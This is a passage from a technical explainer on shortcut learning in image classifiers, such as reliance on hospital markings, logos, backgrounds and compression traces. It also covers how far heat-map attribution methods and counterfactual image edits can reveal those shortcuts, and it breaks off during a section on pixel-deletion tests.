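Whether ink markings are a useful clue depends on which lesions are in the data. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas* kept pictures with markings, on the grounds that all its lesions needed removal and none were harmless. The paper acknowledged that doctors might still have outlined the thickest melanomas differently.

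### Equipment and image processing

X-rays from a single hospital can still differ between departments. Zech and colleagues trained a network to say whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with light and dark reversed and with distinctive lettering. The researchers noticed these differences only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

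Pneumonia was more common in the inpatient X-rays (41.1%) than in those from the emergency department (32.8%), so the X-ray machine used was a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers did not show that their pneumonia network used this clue, but a network that did would have scored higher on a random split of Mount Sinai X-rays.

Even the software that shrinks a picture can matter. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied anomaly detectors, programs that learn from pictures of faultless products and raise an alarm when a new picture looks too different. One simple detector, D2Neighbors, compares a picture with the training pictures pixel by pixel. On five kinds of product, it had an average F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of defects that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.)

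Heat maps showed that the detector responded mostly to the defects, but also noticeably to very fine detail in the background. The researchers then switched to a better resizing program, which smooths jagged edges and so removes much of this detail. The detector's F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Without the fine detail, all pictures got lower anomaly scores, so more of the faulty products fell below the alarm threshold. A factory that noticed the problem could recover some of the loss by lowering the threshold. The score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also fell after the change, from 0.92 to 0.85.

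Other anomaly detectors have similar faults. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heat maps with hand-drawn outlines of the true defects and found that every model it tested relied on the wrong parts of the image in at least some cases.

### Background

The deep network that ignored the tags on horse pictures relied on a different shortcut: it had learned to use blue borders as evidence for "aeroplane". The network accepted only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled out the borders of the others. Around aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue because the pictures ended in sky. The network's output changed strongly when the researchers filled the borders differently.

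They had missed this when they checked heat maps for all 20 categories by hand, and found it only by clustering. Comparing the two classifiers on horses alone would have suggested that the network was sound.

Backgrounds also affect classifiers built on models that learn without labels. Developers often start from such a model, which someone else has trained on a very large number of pictures, and add a small classifier for their own task. Two such models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, learn by matching two altered versions of the same photograph, such as two different crops. In photographs of people holding up a fish, the model can match the crops using only the person in the middle, so training does little to make it represent the fish.

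Kauffmann and colleagues built classifiers for 16 kinds of fish on these models, then tested them only on pictures that contained people, with the mix of fish adjusted so that a person's presence was no longer a clue. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins. A network trained on labels in the ordinary way fell from 86.2% to 84.2%, which suggests that the selected pictures were somewhat harder in any case. SimCLR and Barlow Twins lost about 1.6 and 5.5 percentage points more than that network.

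### Shortcuts in models that others build on

A shortcut in a widely used model can pass to every classifier that developers build on it. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions, is one of the most common starting points. Words in a picture often help to identify its caption, so CLIP responds strongly to text. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the lower left corner.

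The researchers tested the effect of logos on classifiers for eight kinds of truck. The version built on CLIP was the most accurate on the original pictures, at 85.0%. Its accuracy fell to 80.5% when a logo was added to every picture, below the 83.2% of a network trained on labels. After the researchers removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0%. This supports their explanation that the text in the logos caused the errors, because removing the response to text would not have fixed a general difficulty with cluttered pictures.

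PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP adapted to medical images through further training. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to build a COVID-19 detector from two collections of X-rays. One was the NIH collection, and the other was the collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used for positive X-rays, which also contained some negative ones. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It correctly labelled all 45 negative X-rays from NIH, but wrongly labelled ten of the 25 negative X-rays (40%) from the other collection as COVID-19.

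PubMedCLIP rated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of lettering on the images. Negative X-rays from the same collection had similar lettering, which would explain the false alarms. The sample is too small for a precise error rate, but researchers had reported the same pattern for these sources four years earlier. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP and describes such models as a single point of failure for the applications that depend on them.

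Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts come less from the data than from the way the models learn. As evidence, they note that CLIP relied on the logo while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. This comparison does not fully separate the two causes, because CLIP also learned from different images.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, may also take a shortcut by using hints in the wording of a question. A developer can check for this by asking the questions without the picture, since any accuracy above chance must then come from the words. Breaking down scores by diagnosis shows where a model fails, but not which evidence it uses. For example, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* found good average results alongside very poor ones for particular findings on chest X-rays.

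Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the traces that cameras and later processing leave in an image's pixels. Unlike text and logos, these traces are hardly visible to people. They can be informative because people photograph different subjects in different ways. In Re-LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so a model that detects the effects of a long lens has a clue to the subject.

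To find out whether networks use such clues, the researchers changed the compression of the pictures in ImageNet. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each class. They then trained a ResNet-50 on different versions of the dataset. The share of pictures saved with their class's settings ranged from 0% to 100% across versions, and the remaining pictures had randomly chosen settings.

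As the link between class and compression grew stronger, the network became less accurate on the original test pictures and more accurate on test pictures compressed by the same scheme as the training set. A developer who split the dataset at random would test only on the second kind. The network's internal features also carried more information about other properties of the picture, such as the camera's manufacturer, although the researchers had manipulated only the compression.

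When the links between JPEG settings and classes were weak, as they naturally are in ImageNet, accuracy on the original pictures did not fall noticeably. Stojnić and colleagues measured the strength of these links on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to traces of JPEG compression, but that comparison is less reliable because the training procedures also differed slightly.

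The researchers varied the association between camera settings and subject in the captioned web pictures by selecting different pictures, without altering any pixels. They chose three sets of 6.4 million pictures, with associations of 0.166, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.396. Models trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily misled by camera traces and the least accurate at recognising what a picture showed, while those trained on the set with the weakest association were the most accurate. The natural association was therefore already strong enough to reduce accuracy somewhat, even though nobody would notice the camera traces by looking at the pictures.

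## What do heat maps show, and how far can they be believed?

A heat map is an estimate of which pixels led a network to its answer. None of the network's millions of weights records this, so an attribution method has to work it out from the network's behaviour or its internal numbers. Different methods can produce different maps for the same network and picture. People increasingly use the maps to look for shortcuts. In controlled tests, the maps often show a visible shortcut that the user already suspects, but they are much less useful for finding one that nobody suspects, and they sometimes highlight a feature that the network ignores.

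### Switching regions off: LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used in the husky experiment, needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It divides a picture into patches of similar, adjoining pixels and makes many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the score for one class, such as "wolf". It then fits a simple model that predicts the score from the patches that remain:

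g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ is 1 if a copy keeps the first patch and 0 if the patch is grey, and so on. The weight w₁ is the amount that the first patch adds to the score. LIME chooses the weights that make this sum over all the copies as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The classifier's actual score for a copy is f(z), and π(z) is larger for copies more like the original picture, so those copies count for more. LIME also limits the number of patches in the model to keep the result readable, and shows the patches with the largest weights.

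Take an invented photograph with two regions, the animal and the snow:

| Snow | Animal | Wolf score |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.90 |
| Kept | Grey | 0.85 |
| Grey | Kept | 0.15 |
| Grey | Grey | 0.10 |

The starting value w₀ is 0.10, the score with both regions grey. Revealing the snow adds 0.75 and revealing the animal adds 0.05, whether or not the other region is visible. These increases are therefore the fitted weights, and a user can see from them that this classifier relies on the snow.

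The fit is perfect here because the two effects add up. Suppose instead that the score is 0.90 when at least one region is present and 0.10 when both are grey. If all four copies count equally, LIME gives each region a weight of 0.40 and predicts a score of 1.10 for the full picture, which is impossible for a probability. If the copy with both regions grey is ignored, both weights are zero, because removing one region makes no difference while the other remains. Neither result shows a user that snow alone is enough for the answer "wolf".

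### Working backwards through the network: Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Other methods use the numbers inside the network. Many start from the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if one number, such as a pixel's brightness, changed slightly. The simplest heat map shows the gradient at every pixel. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline picture, often all black, to the real one. It then multiplies the result by the difference between the two pictures.

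Grad-CAM uses the gradient at a late stage of the network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, one for each filter, that record how strongly the filter responds in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

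S is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the response of filter k in one cell, and Z is the number of cells. The weight αₖ is the average effect that a small increase in the filter's response has on the score. Suppose one filter responds to fur, with a value of 4 on the animal and 0 on the snow, and another responds to snow, with a value of 0 on the animal and 3 on the snow. If their weights are 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, the map has a value of 0.4 on the animal and 1.5 on the snow. The grid is often only seven cells wide, so the enlarged map is blurry and may not pick out a small mark.

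Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the pixels. It starts with the score at the output and works backwards, layer by layer. Each unit passes its share, called relevance, to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ] × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the output of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight that connects it to unit k in the next layer, and R is relevance. If a unit has relevance 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, they receive 2 and 1. The total stays the same at each step, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up roughly to the score. The basic rule can produce huge values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The LRP-ε version adds a small number to the denominator to prevent this, and the LRP-αβ version handles positive and negative contributions separately.

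These methods measure different things. LIME estimates how the score changes when a patch is removed, a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and LRP divides up the network's existing score. A region can therefore matter a great deal by one measure and hardly at all by another.

### Clustering many heat maps: SpRAy

A shortcut that affects a fifth of a class may not show up in the few heat maps a person has time to examine. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, for this problem. It makes an LRP map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps and measures how similar each one is to the others. It then applies spectral clustering, which links similar maps and looks for groups with many links inside them and few to other maps. A person examines some pictures from each group and decides what they have in common.

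Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to separate the horse pictures that the classifier recognised by their tag from those it recognised by their rider. Users don't have to guess the shortcut in advance, but they still have to recognise it. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that SpRAy finds different patterns of explanation without marking any of them as a shortcut. It also relies on the heat maps, so it cannot find a shortcut that doesn't appear in them.

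### Does the heat map depend on the network?

A heat map that highlights the wolf is not enough to show that the network relied on the wolf, because a method that highlighted the most prominent object in every picture would produce the same map whatever the network did. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes. It is hard to measure because researchers seldom know what the network computes.

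*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed that, at a minimum, a network's heat maps should change if what it has learned is destroyed. In one test, the researchers replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the maps at each stage. In a second test, they trained new networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new pictures, so their heat maps should have looked different from those of properly trained networks.

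Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps, and those of a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network.

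The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and a person might not have noticed anything wrong. But the signs of the scores, which distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, became random almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues explain that Integrated Gradients roughly multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is meaningless. They cite earlier work showing that LRP-ε does the same in some common networks.

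Later researchers questioned whether the tests were fair to the methods that failed. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond most strongly in the same place. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Here, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random one. This test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

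*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified produced different maps when the model's weights were randomized, as plain gradients had in the original study. It also suggested that random weights may make the gradients noisier. A map could then change just because it contains more noise, so passing the test is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

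A more common way to measure faithfulness is to hide or scramble the highest-scoring pixels and see how far the network's performance falls, but earlier work had found that such tests rank methods inconsistently. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposed checking instead whether explanations follow a known trend. Integrated Gradients with added smoothing did better on these tests than the ordinary version. It was also better at showing a shortcut that the researchers had planted, which is some evidence that the trend tests measure something useful.

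### Planted shortcuts that the user can see

When researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, they know roughly what a faithful heat map should look like. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network also told empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

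The researchers compared heat maps from 15 methods with two reference maps, using an index of visual similarity (1 for identical images, close to 0 for unrelated ones). The first reference map gave all the importance to the background. The second also took account of how the method scored the same background without the animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the second map, with LIME at 0.88 and LRP-ε at 0.85. LIME scored 0.59 and LRP-ε 0.65 against the first map, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. These variants had the two highest scores against the second map, so the result can depend heavily on which map researchers treat as correct. Still, most methods gave the background a large share of the importance by either standard.

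Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at pictures of dogs with a classifier's predictions and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for a sound classifier were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said that this classifier's maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some of them still recommended it.

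Participants were more decisive about a classifier trained on partly wrong labels, which received median ratings of 1 or 2. They mostly rejected it because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The heat maps would have helped little, because maps of mislabelled training pictures looked much the same whether the network had learned the right label or the wrong one.

### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

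In the bird and dog pictures, the misleading background was always visible. A developer who inherits a classifier for X-rays may not have that advantage, because the shortcut may be a hospital's tag that is missing from the images she examines. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The researchers linked one class to a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added this signal to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the answers changed to the linked class, they counted the network as relying on the signal. They counted a network as sound only if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

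They used the same index of similarity as before. These are the ranges for the tag across the three tasks:

| Comparison | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Sound network, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |
| Shortcut and sound networks, no tag: similarity to each other | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |

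The methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it (first row), but they also did so when the network ignored it, with scores nearly as high (second row). For the dog photographs, the sound network's gradient maps were slightly closer to a map of the tag (0.76) than the shortcut network's were (0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not have told the two networks apart.

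The third row describes the developer whose pictures contain no tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. But by their own rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did look different for three of the four methods. The developer could make little use of this difference, because she has no second network to compare hers with. Even if she noticed something odd, a map of an X-ray without a tag could not point to the tag. With the blurred background, all the methods did poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

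The study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Only some learned in advance which signals might be misleading. All participants used the same scale from 1 to 5 to rate whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for the shortcut classifier was 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad maps, it was 3 in both groups, so the maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The only median of 2 came from people who knew about the signals and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a network's answers depend on a user-defined concept.

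*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) defends some of the methods. It proposes a measure of how well any kind of explanation can detect an unknown spurious correlation, and its subtitle claims that some may be effective. Adebayo and colleagues themselves accept that heat maps are useful for checking a visible feature the user already suspects. They advise making maps of pictures that contain the feature, for the class it is linked to. Because of the false alarms, it would be sensible to check a positive result by removing the feature and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes.

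### Proofs that some methods cannot always work

The experiments don't show whether better methods could avoid these failures. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods with two popular properties cannot reliably answer a common kind of question. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the picture and its average output for a chosen baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its effect were the whole output. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which divides the output among the features using a rule from game theory.

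Suppose, for example, that a network's only feature is the brightness of a metal marker on an X-ray, from 0 (black) to 1, and the baseline is 0. In network A, the disease score rises steadily from 0.2 at brightness 0 to 0.8 at brightness 1. In network B, it rises from 0.2 to 0.8 by brightness 0.5 and stays there. For a fully bright marker, a complete method has to give an attribution of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in both networks. But dimming that marker slightly lowers the disease score in A and has no effect in B. In a third network, the disease score might rise to 0.8 and return to 0.2 at full brightness. The marker's attribution would then be zero, although dimming it slightly would change that score.

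The theorem extends this to any method that is complete and linear. A user who has only the attribution scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the network responds to small changes in a feature. This holds if the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about and the type of model is flexible enough to bend in the ways that networks A and B do. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

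The theorem concerns the worst case. Any rule that a user applies to the scores fails for some network, but training might seldom produce such a network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on eight standard datasets, including images, and found that they could do badly on average too. The theorem's conditions don't cover the effect of setting a feature to its baseline value, which matters for shortcuts. In the example with one marker, the score of 0.6 is exactly that effect.

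LIME and plain gradients fall outside the theorem because they describe how a network responds to small changes in one picture. They can still be wrong about larger changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the network on many altered inputs, which can work better than a more elaborate attribution method.

Two other works derive limits on heat maps that arise from correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a list of separate feature scores can misdescribe even a simple function with a single group of correlated features. It argues that such failures are unsurprising for very complicated functions. It also proposes scoring groups of features together and proves that this can work where separate scores fail.

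The main theorem of *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete if features are strongly correlated and equally good models differ in which ones they use. ("Complete" here describes a ranking and is a different property from the one above.) If snow and pale light always occur together, one training run may produce a network that relies mainly on snow and the next a network that relies mainly on light, so a faithful ranking has to change between them. That is a problem for someone who wants to know which features matter in general, but less of one for a user deciding whether to trust a particular classifier, since its heat maps ought to reflect what that classifier learned.

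### Does a highlighted watermark mean that the network uses it?

Lapuschkin and colleagues' heat map highlighting the tag on horse pictures is one of the best-known successes of these methods. Cutting the tag out of pictures and pasting it into others showed that the classifier relied on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) question whether the heat map was evidence of this, because LRP might have highlighted the tag whether or not the classifier relied on it.

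They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had one, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the pictures and five sets of starting weights, and tested them on all three. The average AUCs were:

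| Watermark in training | Test: linked to dogs | Test: equally common | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Equally common | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first group of networks clearly used the watermark as a shortcut, since they did much worse when it was no longer correlated with dogs. The second group did about equally well on all three tests, so the watermark must have had little effect on their answers. If heat maps showed which features a network relies on, the watermark should have stood out much more in the first group's maps than in the second's.

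Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and the two versions of LRP, with the same LRP settings that had highlighted the tag on the horses. In all three groups of networks, pixels in the watermarked area had about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average importance when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this relative importance, depending on the method. Whether a network came from the first group or the second explained only 2% to 3%. The researchers conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, meaning how strongly something stands out in the picture.

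To find out what makes these methods highlight a watermark, they stored the same pictures with the pixel values reversed, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. The networks trained on these pictures were about as accurate as before. But LRP-ε and a method related to SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. This fits the 2018 finding that multiplying gradients by pixel values makes the picture itself appear in the heat map. LRP-αβ still gave the watermarked area more importance, so two versions of LRP gave opposite results for the same feature.

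A faithful heat map can also mislead a user who is looking for shortcuts. Suppose the brightness of a suspicious spot on an X-ray is the sum of the disease's effect and the scanner's exposure, while the brightness of the border reflects the exposure alone. A good network would subtract the border's brightness from the spot's. A faithful map would highlight the border because the network uses it, even though the border alone gives no information about the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Clark and colleagues warn that a developer who "corrected" this network might make it less accurate. They also object to measuring faithfulness by hiding important pixels, because this rewards methods for highlighting suppressors.

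Defenders of heat maps can point to several limits of the experiment. The researchers discarded the signs of the scores, even though the signs changed more clearly than anything else in the 2018 tests of Integrated Gradients. Without the signs, a watermark that counts as evidence for "dog" in one network might look the same as a watermark that has mixed effects in another. Every method gave the watermark slightly more importance in the first group of networks than in the second, so the maps contained some information about what the networks had learned. The study used one type of network and did not test LIME or Grad-CAM. It also ran the methods on their default settings, which other researchers have proposed tuning. Clark and colleagues reply that this kind of tuning requires pictures in which people have already marked the right evidence, and that a tuned method may miss evidence nobody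 thought to mark.

### Comparing the heat maps of several networks

If salient objects appear in every network's heat map, comparing maps from different networks may reveal more than examining one. Achara and colleagues compare three networks on the same picture. One is the network under examination, such as a classifier of landbirds and waterbirds. The second learns the same task from data in which birds and backgrounds are not correlated, and the third learns to recognise the background. The method divides each network's heat map into a grid and ranks the cells by importance, which gives three lists of ranks: u for the examined network, w for the second and v for the third. It then calculates a shortcut score:

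shortcut score = correlation of (u − û) with (v − v̂)

Here û and v̂ are the best linear predictions of u and v from w. The score is high if the examined network and the background network emphasise the same places more than the second network's map predicts. An object that stands out equally in all three maps should have less effect on this score than on a single map, although the researchers did not set out to test this. A similar calculation gives a task score, and each cell's contribution to the two scores can be drawn as a map.

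Averaging these maps over a whole dataset could hide a shortcut that affects only some pictures. Achara and colleagues therefore sort the pictures into eight overlapping groups according to how similar their maps are. They tested the method on faces, chest X-rays, skin lesions, tissue samples and a new version of Waterbirds, after deliberately correlating the label with another attribute in each training set. For the X-rays, the task was to find fluid around the lungs, and the other attribute was the patient's sex. The shortcut maps highlighted the area around the breasts and below the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs. The groups also had different error rates. When the researchers used them to select the riskiest fifth of new pictures, that fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors.

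It is less certain that the shortcut maps show what the networks relied on. For a ResNet on Waterbirds, covering the cells with the highest task scores lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random cells. Covering the cells with the highest shortcut scores raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but it slightly widened the accuracy gap between the groups of birds the network classified best and worst. Removing a shortcut should have narrowed that gap. On the X-rays, covering the shortcut cells narrowed a ResNet's gap by 5.9 points, but covering random cells narrowed it by 5.7. Covering part of a picture also makes it unlike the training pictures, which complicates these comparisons.

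A positive contribution can even come from a cell that both networks rank lower than expected, so Achara and colleagues warn against reading the maps as direct evidence of cause. The user must also name an attribute and have data labelled with it, so the method can show where a shortcut appears and which pictures it affects only if someone already suspects that shortcut.

### What a clean heat map is worth

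Suppose a developer has 200 classifiers, half of which rely on a shortcut. She makes heat maps for each classifier and calls them clean if they highlight only relevant evidence. Suppose also that the maps are clean for 20 of the 100 classifiers with a shortcut and 70 of the 100 without one. Then 20 of the 90 classifiers with clean maps rely on a shortcut, so clean maps lower the chance of a shortcut from 50% to about 22%.

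This works only for shortcuts that the maps can show. If the shortcut is a slight blur or a trace of the scanner that no heat map reveals, the maps will be clean just as often with it as without it. In that case, 70 classifiers with the shortcut and 70 without it would have clean maps, so the chance of a shortcut would stay at 50%. If half of the 100 faulty classifiers have a visible shortcut and half an invisible one, 45 of them will have clean maps, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 39%.

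Using a second attribution method may not help much, because methods that multiply gradients by pixel values are likely to fail on the same pictures. If the second method always gave the same result as the first, the chance of a visible shortcut after two clean results would stay at 22%. If the two methods made their mistakes independently, it would fall to about 8%, because 4 faulty classifiers and 49 sound ones would pass both checks.

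## What can be learned by changing the image and watching the answer?

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a wolf on snow a wolf score of 0.90. Someone replaces the snow with grass, without changing the animal, and runs the classifier again. If the score falls to 0.20, the new background caused the fall, because nothing else changed. The background doesn't determine whether an animal is a wolf, so the classifier relies on a shortcut, at least for this photograph.

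Most heat maps are made without running the network again on an altered image, so they can highlight a watermark that has little effect on the answer. LIME is an exception because it runs the network on altered copies. Removing the watermark and running the network again measures the effect directly. If the network doesn't use the watermark, the answer stays the same.

The inference is reliable only if the edit changes just the intended feature. If the person who replaced the snow also blurred the wolf's outline, the blur may have caused the fall in the score. A second edit can serve as a control, as when DeGrave's study of COVID-19 classifiers swapped random patches as well as side markers. Judging whether the changed feature is irrelevant also requires knowledge of the task.

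An unchanged answer is weaker evidence. As in the LIME example where either region was enough, a second cue may keep the answer the same until someone removes both. (Philosophers ask a related question about beliefs, namely whether a true belief could easily have been false.)

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut the objects out of the test pictures with a program that traces outlines, and pasted each one onto a background from another picture. The new background came from a picture of the same class in one version, and from a randomly chosen class in another, so that it gave no information about the object.

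The first version is the control. Its pictures have the same rough edges and leftover traces of the old background as those in the second version, but their backgrounds still suit the class. These are the results for two networks of the same design, ResNet-50:

| Test pictures | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background from the same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
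| Background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |

Both networks lose about 20 points between the first row and the last, so without the control they would look equally dependent on backgrounds. But the network trained on all of ImageNet loses 13.9 points to cutting and pasting and only 6.0 to the misleading background, while the other loses 6.4 and 14.3. Xiao and colleagues found that neither the number of classes nor the amount of training data explained much of this difference.

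They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background caused this error for 52% of the non-insect objects. These figures are much higher than the average loss because the backgrounds were chosen to mislead the network. They also reported that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly, but this figure compares original pictures with pasted ones, so it includes some damage from the pasting.

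"Noise or Signal: The Role of Image Backgrounds in Object Recognition" compared several networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at guessing the class from the background alone, yet were misled less by background swaps. So a network can get more information from the background and still give the object more weight when the two conflict.

Later networks still lose accuracy in such tests. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks, including vision-language models such as CLIP and vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and exchange information between them. The researchers removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes with software, and inserted other objects, ranging from closely related to the original to very different from it. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the worst-matched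 objects than for the best-matched. All the test pictures contained pasted objects, so pasting alone cannot explain the difference, which remained after the researchers accounted for the object's size and position.

The steady decline depends on how one measures the match between object and background. Bersch and colleagues called two classes similar if ten trained classifiers used similar weights to recognise them. When they instead used distances from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, the curve had a different shape. On a minority of backgrounds, mostly human-made scenes, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene.

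### Shape against texture

Swapping cues is harder when both belong to the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. They first tried removing the texture. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but this may have been because they needed texture or because they would fail on any picture so unlike their training photographs.

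The researchers therefore kept both cues and made them conflict. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface pattern of another, to produce 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The source pictures were limited to those that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither cue.

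Among answers that matched one of the two cues, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. Answers that matched neither cue were common because style transfer made many of the images hard to recognise.

The networks date from 2012 to 2015, and their preference for texture depends partly on their training data. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, its answer matched the shape rather than the texture 81% of the time. So a figure for an old network is a poor guide to a new one trained on different data.

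Whether texture counts as a shortcut is also debatable. Elephant skin is part of an elephant, unlike the grass beneath it, and a tissue's texture may be what a pathologist looks for. The experiment shows which cue the network follows when shape and texture conflict. A user who considers both cues relevant may still worry about the result, because a network that follows texture could fail on a toy elephant or a shaved cat.

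### A few pixels are enough

A researcher can also delete as much of the picture as possible without changing the answer. Carter, Jain and colleagues did this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), using CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. They repeatedly masked the remaining pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. The last pixels left are those that best support the answer on their own.

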